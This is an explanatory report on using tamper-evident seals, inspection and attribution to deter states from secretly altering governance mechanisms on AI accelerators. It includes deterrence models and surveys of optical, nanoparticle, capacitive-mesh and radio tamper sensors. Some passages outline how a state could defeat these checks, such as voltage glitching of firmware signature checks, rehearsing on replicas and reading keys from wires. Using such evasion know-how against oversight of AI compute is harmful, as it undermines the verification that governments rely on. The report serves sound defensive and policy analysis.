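# Tamper evidence and attribution as a way to deter states from breaking the controls on AI chips

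## What is being proposed, and why settle for evidence of tampering?

AI accelerators are the specialised chips on which companies and governments train and run large AI models. Several proposals for governing AI would attach rules to these chips, such as a limit on the computation used for a single model, and would use the hardware itself to prove that its owner is complying. But a state that owns the hardware can also take it apart. Some of the proposals therefore aim only to ensure that tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find and trace to the state responsible, so that the threat of sanctions or other penalties deters states from trying it.

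Suppose a state holds 100,000 accelerators under an agreement of this sort with its rivals. A counter in each chip records how much computation the chip has performed. The state wants to train a model above the ceiling, but it does not want to leave the agreement openly, because its rivals would then stop restraining themselves. So its officials consider sending some chips to a laboratory, altering the counters, and putting the chips back in their racks.

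A holding of 100,000 chips is large but plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which gives this state about 0.5 per cent. They also equate 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100 accelerator with about 10 megawatts of power, the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre. If the 100,000 chips sit together, the rivals know where they are but not what has happened to them inside the building.

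The number of chips the state would have to alter depends on the rule it wants to break. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of a restricted type over 56 days. Those runs would use about 16 and 2 per cent of the state's stock. Other violations need far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to smuggle a powerful model out of a controlled system.

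### Rules built into chips

The counter in this example is an on-chip governance mechanism, which is a function in the chip or in attached hardware that helps someone other than the user check or limit what the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds. A chip might produce a trustworthy report of the work it has done. It might show which other chips it is connected to, which matters because training a large model takes many chips with fast links between them. It might show roughly where it is. Or it might run only while it has a valid licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer renews periodically.

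Parts of this already exist in commercial products. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Both examples come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remote checks of this kind rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. The device signs with a secret key stored inside it, so anyone who extracts the key can forge these statements.

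Physical possession also favours the attacker because the owner can interfere with the chip while it is working. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware, the low-level code that controls a device's hardware. Many chips check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware each time they start. The attacker installs altered firmware, starts the chip, and disturbs its supply voltage at the exact moment of the check. On a chip without defences against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the altered code runs. Designers can counter the attack by, for example, repeating the check several times and comparing the results. But they have to settle the defences before the chip leaves the factory, while the owner has time to experiment and can spoil a few chips while learning. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine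 Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a state can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that have proved reliable against the real system.

According to CNAS, commercial chip makers do not typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who possesses the hardware.

### Three kinds of protection and two kinds of violator

Engineers distinguish three things a protection can do about tampering. A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult, slow or costly. A household safe is like this: a burglar with a good drill and a free weekend will get in. A tamper-evident device keeps a trace of the interference that a later inspection can find, as a jam jar does when the button in its lid pops up after someone has broken the vacuum. The lid stops nobody from eating the jam. A tamper-responsive device acts when it senses interference. Some clothes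 shops use a tag of this sort, which bursts and stains the coat if a thief prises it off; a chip might erase its keys or disable itself. (Writers on AI chips also use "tamper-proof", for protection that no attacker can overcome. For a chip in the hands of a state this is so far a hope.)

One device can combine all three properties, though each requires something different from other people. The jar lid is cheap and simple, but someone has to inspect it in person.

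Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on the violator. A covert violator breaks the rules only if it expects to stay undetected. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. An open violator doesn't try to hide what it is doing, so evidence of tampering adds little to what others could learn by watching.

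Cankaya argues that an openly hostile attacker can try every method as often as it likes, whereas a covert one is caught if it fails to stay hidden even once. Inspectors facing a covert violator can therefore check a random sample of devices instead of making every device impregnable, provided the penalty for being caught once is severe enough to deter cheating. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state working in secret might employ hundreds of specialists to circumvent the controls, while one that had openly broken its treaty commitments might employ thousands. A covert violator can also become an open one. The state with the 100,000 accelerators, for example, may cheat in secret this year and openly next year if there is a crisis.

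### How tamper evidence came to be the aim

CNAS's January 2024 proposal dealt mainly with American export controls on AI chips. CNAS argued that the defences of on-chip mechanisms should depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It proposed adding protection in stages, which could start with licences enforced by firmware. Tamper evidence would be a "promising and relatively feasible next step", sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would move towards tamper-proofing, so that fewer inspections were needed. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

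The idea gained a firmer place in three April 2025 reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each accelerator in a secure enclosure, a housing meant to reveal or prevent physical access, together with a second, simpler chip that observes the data and instructions going in and out. In their overview, they call for a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the keys when anybody interferes with it. In the technical volume, however, Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, so long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the agreement is about what the chips have done, a delay between the tampering and its discovery is tolerable. To guarantee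 what the chips will do in future, they want a device that disables itself, because the owner could otherwise defeat the protection and carry on openly. They also expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker to build, since these probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari criticizes writers on the subject for treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks. Ansari argues that the right question is who is attacking, and distinguishes three tiers of attacker.

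| Tier | Attacker | Likely methods | What the protection must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions | Voltage disturbances, or inferring keys from a chip's power use and emissions, on selected chips | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
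| 3 | States with semiconductor laboratories | Opening chips, probing their circuits or rewiring them with an ion beam; backdoors planted in the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari gives up on keeping out third-tier attackers, since a state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits. But the laboratory has to work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of them. The model to follow is then the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with declared nuclear material but cannot physically prevent its misuse.

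The argument is qualitative, and it depends heavily on how long each chip takes to alter. Suppose the state in the example sets up 50 workstations, each of which can alter one chip a day. It would need 320 days to alter 16,000 chips, enough for a training run on the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, and six weeks to alter the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. If its engineers cut the job to an hour and worked round the clock, the 16,000 chips would take less than two weeks. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious than Ansari on this point. They think the feasibility of a large campaign depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification, and that an open violator that found a weakness in the hardware could set up a systematic process for exploiting it.

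The scaling argument also does not apply to some attacks. Exploiting a flaw in the firmware or in the logic of the rules may work on the whole fleet without anybody opening a chip. Ansari regards compromise of the supply chain as the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing spreads through an entire production run, and no seal records it because the chips arrive already altered. An attacker who needs only one chip, for example to steal a model, does not have to tamper with thousands. The case for tamper evidence against states is therefore strongest for violations that require physical work on many chips after delivery, and large secret training runs may well be of that kind.

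### What has to happen for the state to be deterred

Several recent proposals take this approach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines on-site inspections, location checks based on signal travel time, and other measures for export controls, all of which detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. For a state to be penalized for tampering, five steps must succeed, each depending on the one before. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, a state that tampered would face a penalty only about a third of the time.

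1. *The tampering leaves a trace.* The holder state, which has the chips on its territory or controls the organisation that operates them, must be unable to open a chip and restore it so well that nothing shows. The trace may be physical damage to an enclosure or a record of changed firmware.

2. *Someone finds it.* This falls to the inspecting party, the state or body entitled to check the chips for tampering. Nobody will examine all 100,000 closely, so the inspecting party must choose which to examine and must have access to those it chooses. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections backed by a register of which actor owns which chip and, ideally, where each one is. They think such a register could become unnecessary if devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and they consider that very unlikely when states first come to rely on the technology.

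3. *The finding is tied to a state.* A broken seal may be the work of the holder state, of someone else who had access to the chip, or of a careless technician. It may also be a false alarm, a sign of tampering on a device that nobody tampered with. Cankaya's example from the digital side is a failed check that could come from an evasion attempt or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If violators can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, deterrence weakens; if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement collapses. A defeat of the protections that inspectors can both detect and tie to a responsible state is an attributable break.

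4. *Other governments accept it.* The inspecting party may be a rival with its own reasons to accuse, and the holder state will deny the charge. Cankaya recalls the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

5. *A penalty follows.* Aarne and Petrie concentrate on detection when they discuss how to defend the chips, and take it as an assumption that retaliation of some form can deter the attacks that others are able to detect.

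## When does the risk of being caught deter a state?

Before sending any chips to the laboratory, the officials in the example must weigh the gain from tampering against a penalty they may never face. A short inequality describes this choice.

Let G be the gain from tampering and L the loss from punishment, measured in the same units. Let d be the chance of punishment if the state tampers, and f the chance of punishment if it does not. A state that tampers can expect G − dL on average. A state that complies can expect −fL, because its rivals may punish it by mistake. It does better to comply when −fL is larger than G − dL, or, after rearranging, when

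(d − f) × L > G.

Economists use the same condition for ordinary crime. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derive it in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* for someone deciding whether to commit a crime when courts sometimes acquit the guilty and convict the innocent. This simple form assumes that the violator keeps the gain even if punished and cares only about average outcomes. All four quantities are the state's own estimates, so a secret method of finding tampered chips doesn't deter the state until it suspects that inspectors have one.

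### Why punishing the innocent weakens the threat

A state is deterred by how much tampering raises its chance of punishment. Suppose d is the chance that it is punished if it tampers, f is the chance that it is punished if it complies, and L is its loss from punishment. If d is 0.3 and f is zero, the threat is worth 0.3L. If f rises to 0.1, the threat is worth only 0.2L, the same as if f had stayed at zero and worse detection had lowered d to 0.2. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence by raising the expected loss from complying, just as missed detection weakens it by lowering the expected loss from tampering. If a state expects the same sanctions whether or not it tampers, the threat does not deter it.

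Rizzolli and Stanca, who credit this result to a 1986 paper by Png, add that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than failing to punish the guilty if the person deciding whether to offend dislikes risk, because a fine hurts an honest person more than a thief who can pay it out of the loot. In their two laboratory experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another under different rates of error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when they held the expected benefit of stealing constant, after allowing for attitudes to risk. The participants were individuals, and a government may weigh a false accusation differently.

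The two errors count equally only if d stays the same when f rises. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that d often rises too. Someone who robs a bank can still be convicted of somebody else's robbery. That risk adds the same amount to d and to f, so the difference between them doesn't change. The same applies to a holder state if a rival's agents might tamper with its chips, since they might do so whether or not the state is cheating.

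Seals that fail by accident are an intermediate case. Suppose the state faces at most one penalty, accidents lead to one with probability f, and real tampering independently leads to one with probability t. A state that tampers is then punished with probability d = f + t(1 − f), and a state that complies is punished with probability f. The deterrent is the difference, d − f = t(1 − f). A 10 per cent chance of wrongful punishment would therefore reduce the deterrent by a tenth, from t to 0.9t. If t is small, this reduction is much less than ten percentage points.

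Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that wrongful convictions generally do weaken deterrence. Lando also concedes that a second penalty may deter people less than the first. The threat of more sanctions may therefore do little to deter a state already under heavy sanctions for something it did not do.

False alarms can also undermine inspections. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) models an inspector who chooses whether to verify that a state is keeping an arms control treaty. If the state complies, verification can only produce false alarms, which leave both sides worse off, so the inspector prefers not to verify. But if the inspector doesn't verify, the state prefers to cheat. Avenhaus therefore finds no equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy alone) where the state always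 complies. Compliance becomes possible if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces in advance the rate of false alarms it will accept. For AI chips, this is a reason to write inspections into the agreement, so that the inspecting party cannot quietly drop them after a few years without finding a violation.

### Good seals and a weak deterrent

If we ignore wrongful punishment, d is the product of the probabilities of the five steps from trace to punishment. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The right-hand column assumes a loss of 50 from punishment and a gain of 10 from tampering.

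| Step | Illustrative chance | Chance needed to deter, with the other steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The tampering leaves a trace | 0.8 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Someone finds the trace | 0.9 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Inspectors tie it to the state | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Other governments accept the finding | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| A penalty follows | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The product 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 is about 0.15, so the expected penalty is about 7.6. This is less than the gain of 10, so the state tampers, even though four out of five acts of tampering leave a trace and inspectors find nine out of ten of those traces.

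To deter the state, d has to exceed 0.2. Perfect seals would raise it only to 0.19, and perfect seals and inspections together would raise it to 0.21, just enough. Making a step certain divides d by that step's current probability, so perfect seals would raise d by a quarter, while certain punishment would double it. Raising the probability of the penalty step from 0.5 to 0.7 would be enough on its own, as would a heavier penalty, with a loss of 67 or more. Whether states reliably punish such violations is a separate, empirical question.

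Engineers could still help, because the quality of a trace affects the later steps too. Suppose a new seal leaves a trace no more often than the old one, but shows more clearly when and how somebody opened it. If that raised the third step to 0.8 and the fourth to 0.7, d would be just over 0.2 and the state would comply. In this example, making the evidence clearer deters the state more effectively than making the seal more sensitive.

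### Adversaries who cheat only if they can hide it

Cryptographers have studied a similar trade-off between perfect protection and a good chance of catching cheats. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) is about secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate something from their private data without revealing the data. In an electronic auction, for example, bidders could learn who had won without seeing the losing bids.

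Earlier work mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything. Protection against semi-honest adversaries was efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which corresponds to a covert violator of a chip agreement. They believe this model fits many commercial, political and diplomatic settings.

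Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy can cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. The requirement has to be relative to p because an adversary that cheats only one time in a hundred can't be caught half the time. Under this definition, cheating may still succeed and the adversary may learn everybody's secrets, but it runs a known risk of being caught if it tries.

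Aumann and Lindell achieve this with a form of random inspection. One party has to prepare an encrypted version of the calculation and might prepare a false one, so the protocol makes it prepare two copies. The other party opens one at random to check it, and uses the unopened copy for the real calculation. A cheat has to guess which copy will stay closed, so ε, the chance of being caught, is one half. If there are ten copies and the other party opens nine, ε is nine tenths.

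Much of this also applies to chips. The state holding the chips, too, has to alter them before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. But the cryptographic version is easier for the inspector in several ways.

Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties are practically never accused, which amounts to setting f at zero, because a cheat could otherwise blame a fault in the protocol. Their basic definition even allows a party that stops halfway to be counted as a cheat. They argue that an honest party can save its progress and restart after a crash, so a crash that destroyed everything at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. An honest state with a cracked seal cannot recover in this way.

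The deterrence factor also covers fewer steps than d does. In the protocol, all the honest participants learn who cheated, which corresponds roughly to the first three steps in the table. In the example, the combined chance of these steps is about 0.5, the same as ε in the two-copy protocol, but the chance of punishment is only 0.15. Aumann and Lindell do not model the punishment. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that the victim in the basic model also cannot prove the cheating to outsiders.

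Deterrence also depends on whether a state keeps what it gained by cheating after it is caught. Aumann and Lindell offer three versions of their definition, and in the strictest, a cheat whom the others detect learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a bank robber keep the money after being caught. If punishment also removed the gain from chip tampering, the condition for deterrence would become (d − f) × L > (1 − d) × G. In the example, the right-hand side would fall from 10 to about 8.5, which is still more than the expected penalty of 7.6, so the state would still not be deterred. Secret training runs look more like the weaker version, because a state can copy a trained model and hide it before anyone imposes a penalty.

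### Staying hidden every time

Cankaya applies the covert model to an agreement on AI computing between rival states. In this version, a state is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This is the inequality above, assuming that no state is wrongly punished and that every detection leads to a penalty. Inspectors can also combine several imperfect checks, because a covert violator has to evade every one.

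If each altered chip has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the operation, independently of the others, a state that alters 100 chips has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden, and one that alters 300 has a 5 per cent chance. But even certain detection would only get the state in the example as far as the third step, and d would still be 0.21.

The independence assumption is also doubtful because, as Cankaya acknowledges, a state can rehearse on replicas. If a method of opening an enclosure has left no visible trace in a thousand rehearsals, it will probably leave none on the real chips either. The state's chance of staying hidden then depends mainly on whether the method works, so altering more chips adds little risk. Rehearsal doesn't help a cheating party in Aumann and Lindell's protocol, because the other party makes a new choice each time about which copy to open. A state likewise can't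 learn from rehearsal which chips inspectors will pick, but it can learn how to alter chips without leaving traces that inspectors would find.

Cankaya answers that the attacker would still have to get through all the layers of defence at once, on every attempt. The attacker would have to make a monitoring device produce plausible false records, because the inspecting party would notice missing records if the device were switched off. Cankaya also assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment, and expects seals alone to be inadequate against a highly capable state for the near future, and possibly permanently. The claim that a covert violator must stay hidden every time is therefore much stronger for Cankaya's whole system than for sealed chips that inspectors visit occasionally.

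### When discovery comes too late

The inequality leaves out timing, but a penalty next year may do little to deter a violation that brings a gain this month. Avenhaus analyses a case in which the gain grows steadily until inspectors discover the violation. A thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and a fixed penalty always follows. With no other inspections, the state complies only if the penalty exceeds a full year's gain.

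With one interim inspection and no false alarms, Avenhaus's formula implies that the penalty need only exceed half a year's gain if the inspection is perfectly reliable, because no violation can then last more than six months. If the inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed two thirds of a year's gain. If it is perfectly reliable and the state cannot observe when it happens, the penalty need only exceed about 37 per cent of a year's gain. A holder state would usually notice inspectors arriving at its data centre, but it might not notice a remote check.

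Most of the gain from a secret training run probably comes at the end, since a half-trained model may be worth little, and nobody can take back a finished one. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses "critical time" to mean the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days, so an annual inspection could find every altered chip and still come ten months after a run of that length ended.

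Let s be the chance that discovery ends the run before it is finished, and suppose that an unfinished run is worth nothing. The condition becomes (d − f) × L > (1 − s) × G. In the example, stopping one run in four would reduce the expected gain from 10 to 7.5, just below the expected penalty. Faster inspection could therefore restore deterrence even if other governments respond as before. But this works only if the state stops once inspectors catch it, and a chip that is only tamper-evident will keep running.

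Aarne and Petrie make the effect of delay explicit in a model of two rival powers. The penalty for cheating is that the other side, on discovering it, abandons its own restraint, and the two race to develop AI. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the side that cheated first would win. Cheating does not pay if

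W × (1 − c) × q < 1.

If cheating is discovered quickly, q stays close to one half, but a long undetected head start raises it. With assumed values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for c, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74, and Aarne and Petrie think inspections could plausibly be quick enough to keep it there. If W is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so the agreement is stable only if the cheat gets almost no head start. They acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that accounting for this could make cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

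### Large gains and open violation

Since d − f cannot exceed 1, no inspection system can deter a state whose gain is larger than the loss it faces. The practical limit is lower. If a state tampers openly and admits it, the first four steps are in effect complete, but the last step still has only a 0.5 chance in the example, so the expected penalty is 25.

Suppose for simplicity that tampering is worth the same to the state whether it is secret or open. If the gain is below 7.6, the original system already deters it. If the gain is between 7.6 and 25, the state will tamper in secret but would not do so openly. Better evidence can help here, because it brings the expected penalty for secret tampering closer to the penalty for open tampering. If the gain is above 25, the state would go ahead even if everyone knew, and no improvement in seals, inspection or attribution would change its mind.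 (Secret tampering may be worth more than open tampering, because rivals who don't know about it carry on restraining themselves. The state would then need a larger total gain before it was willing to act openly.)

Cankaya assumes that even in the worst case, members of an agreement would want to keep any evasion secret. This assumption is reasonable for the middle range of cases, but risky for a state that thinks a great deal is at stake or already expects the agreement to collapse.

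After inspectors catch a state violating the controls in secret, it can also continue openly. If its rivals have already imposed every sanction they are willing to impose, it faces no further penalty for continuing. Aarne and Petrie warn that in an agreement based only on verification, the participants still hold large amounts of computing power, which they could immediately put to the uses they had given up. Rivals who want a state to stop after it is caught therefore need to keep some penalty in reserve.

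## How can physical tampering be made to leave a lasting trace?

The example above assumes that four out of five acts of tampering leave a trace. On an ordinary server, the share may be much lower. Researchers at KU Leuven (2025) found a flaw in highly protected cloud servers that an attacker with access to the motherboard can exploit without leaving any trace.

A trace also has to last until an inspector arrives, which may take months, and in the meantime the state can repair or replace whatever it damaged. If its engineers cut a padlock off an enclosure, they can buy an identical one. Designers therefore look for features that the state cannot buy or remake because they formed by chance, such as the positions of thousands of particles in a lump of resin. These random material or electrical features form a physical fingerprint, which identifies an object, is hard to copy, and changes if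 somebody disturbs the object. Engineers call an electronic version a physically unclonable function (PUF). The inspecting party records the fingerprint when it seals the equipment and later checks that it hasn't changed.

### Seals with a random pattern

*Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) traces optical fingerprints to arms control, where engineers developed tags of reflective particles to identify individual strategic weapons.

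*Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) describes a later version, from 2002, that uses glass spheres in epoxy resin. Nobody controls where the spheres end up as the resin sets. When a laser shines into the block, the light scatters off many spheres in turn and forms a pattern of bright and dark specks on a camera. Software converts the pattern into a string of bits. Moving the laser or changing its polarisation gives a different pattern, so one block can produce many strings.

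The inspecting party could seal an enclosure by fixing such a block across the joint, so that opening the joint would crack the block or pull it off. The inspecting party would record the block's patterns for several laser positions and keep the records at home. On a visit, the inspector would shine the laser from one of those positions and compare the new pattern with the recorded one. A crack would shift some of the spheres, changing the path of the light and therefore the pattern.

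The two strings never fully match, because the inspector can't put the laser and camera back in exactly the same place. The inspector therefore measures the fraction of bits that differ. This is about half for two unrelated patterns and should be much lower for two readings of an undisturbed seal, so the inspector accepts anything below a threshold in between. A strict threshold would reject some undisturbed seals, but a loose one might accept a seal that somebody had opened and carefully repaired. *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) describes experiments with tiny polystyrene spheres on glass. Small shifts had a large effect on the bits, so the experimenters used software to line up the two pictures before comparing them.

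According to *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material*, nobody had cloned or modelled the glass-sphere version. But it is hard to measure and calibrate, and it gives relatively few distinct patterns, so someone who had it for long enough might record them all. In a chip agreement, such a record would matter most if the inspecting party relied on equipment at the site to send it the readings. Only a physical copy can fool an inspector who brings a laser and examines the block in person.

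This kind of seal protects only the joint it covers. If the state can cut through the enclosure wall somewhere else and repair the hole, the seal will still pass inspection.

### Gold particles on the chip package

The manufacturer could put a random pattern on the chip itself instead of sealing a box. Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, use randomly scattered gold nanoparticles. A dark-field microscope, which shows the particles as bright spots against a dark background, first photographs them. Software then measures each particle's position and radius and calculates the distances between particles. Scraping, heating or tearing the package changes these distances by moving or removing particles. An inspector would later take another photograph, and a neural network called RAPTOR would compare the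 two sets of measurements.

The network has to distinguish tampering from ordinary wear, since heat, humidity and abrasion also disturb the particles. Wilson and colleagues report 97.6 per cent accuracy under difficult conditions, 6.4 per cent better than the best of three older methods. Checking a pattern took 80 milliseconds, so a computer could check all 100,000 chips in the example in a little over two hours. However, somebody would first have to photograph the patterns, and a heat sink or cooling plate normally covers the top of an AI chip.

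Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* explains that the team simulated the tampering. The simulations included natural changes, temperature fluctuations, malicious damage and random shifts of the particles. The result therefore measures how well software can distinguish kinds of simulated change, and doesn't show how well a state laboratory could restore the pattern on a real chip. Purdue calls RAPTOR a proof of concept. An error rate of 2.4 per cent would mean 2,400 wrong verdicts among 100,000 chips, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many would be false alarms.

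### Walls that generate a key

Many security devices, such as the modules that banks use to protect encryption keys, have a mesh of fine conductive tracks in their walls. A drill or blade that breaks or connects the tracks changes their electrical properties, and a circuit inside the device detects the change. Little public information exists about how manufacturers build these meshes, so *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* (jaseg, 2026) surveyed about 30 devices. Most had meshes made with ordinary circuit-board processes, with features half a millimetre wide or larger. A mesh made by silkscreen printing, the process used for keyboard membranes, could match or beat the security of most of them. Commercial meshes are therefore some way from the best that engineers could build.

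A mesh can also serve as a fingerprint. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes B-TREPID, an 18.5 by 9 centimetre envelope that wraps around a casing with a circuit board inside. The envelope has two layers of 16 winding copper electrodes each, separated by a film of insulating plastic. Each electrode in one layer is paired with every electrode in the other, which makes 256 pairs. The capacitance of a pair (how much charge it stores at a given voltage) depends partly on tiny random variations in manufacturing.

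When the manufacturer closes the envelope, the circuit inside measures these capacitances, calculates a secret key from them, and uses it to encrypt other keys that the device needs. The circuit doesn't have to store the secret key, because it can calculate it again from new measurements each time the device starts. Cutting or drilling the envelope changes the capacitances, so the circuit calculates the wrong key and the device can't decrypt the other keys.

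An inspector can therefore check the device easily by sending it a random number to sign. A device with a damaged envelope can't recover its signing key. Patching the hole doesn't help, because the patch would have to reproduce the original capacitances almost exactly. The inspector can run this test over a network, without travelling to the data centre.

As with the optical seal, the measurements vary a little each time, for example with temperature. The device therefore stores correction data that let it recover the same key from slightly different measurements. Too little correction will sometimes leave an intact device unable to recover its key, while too much may let a damaged envelope still produce the right one. To find out how much real enclosures vary, researchers measured 50 of these envelopes and 115 covers of a related design that protects only part of a device.

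Petrie and Aarne consider fingerprints of this sort a mixture of tamper evidence and tamper response, with the advantage that they need no battery. They also note that calculating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks, and that a well-equipped attacker might read the key from wires and registers while the device is using it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the fingerprint. If an attacker did copy the key, the signatures would still look valid, and only an inspector who examined the envelope in person could find the damage.

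Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, try to get more information out of a mesh by sending a very short electrical pulse along its tracks and recording the echoes, which change if somebody touches or rewires a track. Their circuit uses less than €10 of components and works with standard circuit boards. In their tests, a simple classifier detected several advanced kinds of attack without missing any.

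### Measuring the inside of a box by radio

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, and it cannot be resealed once opened. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) propose measuring the space inside a case instead of using a mesh. They put two antennas in a closed metal case. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the walls and components many times before reaching the other, so the received signal's strength at each frequency depends on the position of everything in the case. Any new object, even a thin needle, changes some of the reflections.

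The system records a reference reading at the start, covering 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and then compares new readings with it. If the signal at one frequency has strength a in the reference and b in the new reading, the difference between them is

1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The score for each frequency is 0 if the two signal strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. A signal that doubled in strength would score 0.2. The system averages the scores over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

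Staat and colleagues tested this by having a robot lower needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle only 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a working server, because its fans moved and its temperature varied with the workload. Before the server test began, the researchers took 300 readings under varying loads and used them to discard the least stable 30 per cent of frequencies. They then repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres over ten days. The readings with and without the needle were mostly far apart, but they overlapped slightly at a few moments, when the system could not have detected the needle.

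These results apply to the 117 of 170 possible needle positions that were tested. Staat and colleagues left out nearly all the others because the antennas covered them poorly, and protecting those areas would take more antennas. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. Most of the experiments also relied on a costly laboratory analyser, though radio chips costing under $5 each gave satisfactory, if somewhat less accurate, results.

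The system is tamper-responsive: it monitors itself continuously and erases the secret keys when it raises an alarm. The missing keys are the lasting trace, and an inspector wouldn't normally read the radio signal. The system needs a battery because it must treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. If a few hundred batteries went flat in a data centre, it could therefore look as if somebody had opened a few hundred servers.

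Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) add a reflecting surface that can change the pattern of radio waves inside the case. They worry that a determined attacker might replicate or simulate the case to learn how the system reacts to an attack, the same rehearsal problem that Cankaya raises for a whole data centre. They also warn that designers who fit a radio system into an existing computer can't easily predict which areas the signal will cover.

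### Heat, coolant and repairs

According to Petrie and Aarne, an Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. A rack of 72 such chips can give off 86 kilowatts. All of this heat has to escape through or around the enclosure.

The enclosure's wall can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it then has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contains the cooling plate, any opening that lets air or liquid through the wall is a possible way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path through, and using radio to check that the foam keeps its shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses it.

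Repairs are a problem because replacing a broken part means opening the enclosure. If 1 chip in 100 needs attention each year, a rack of 72 has about an even chance of needing a repair that year. The operator could instead include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, as manufacturers of solid-state drives do with spare memory. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks than in the grid networks that link Google's AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routing of data. With a radio system, a technician could close the case after a repair and record a new reference. But the inspecting party would have to approve each new reference, since the state could otherwise open a case, alter the chips and record the result as normal.

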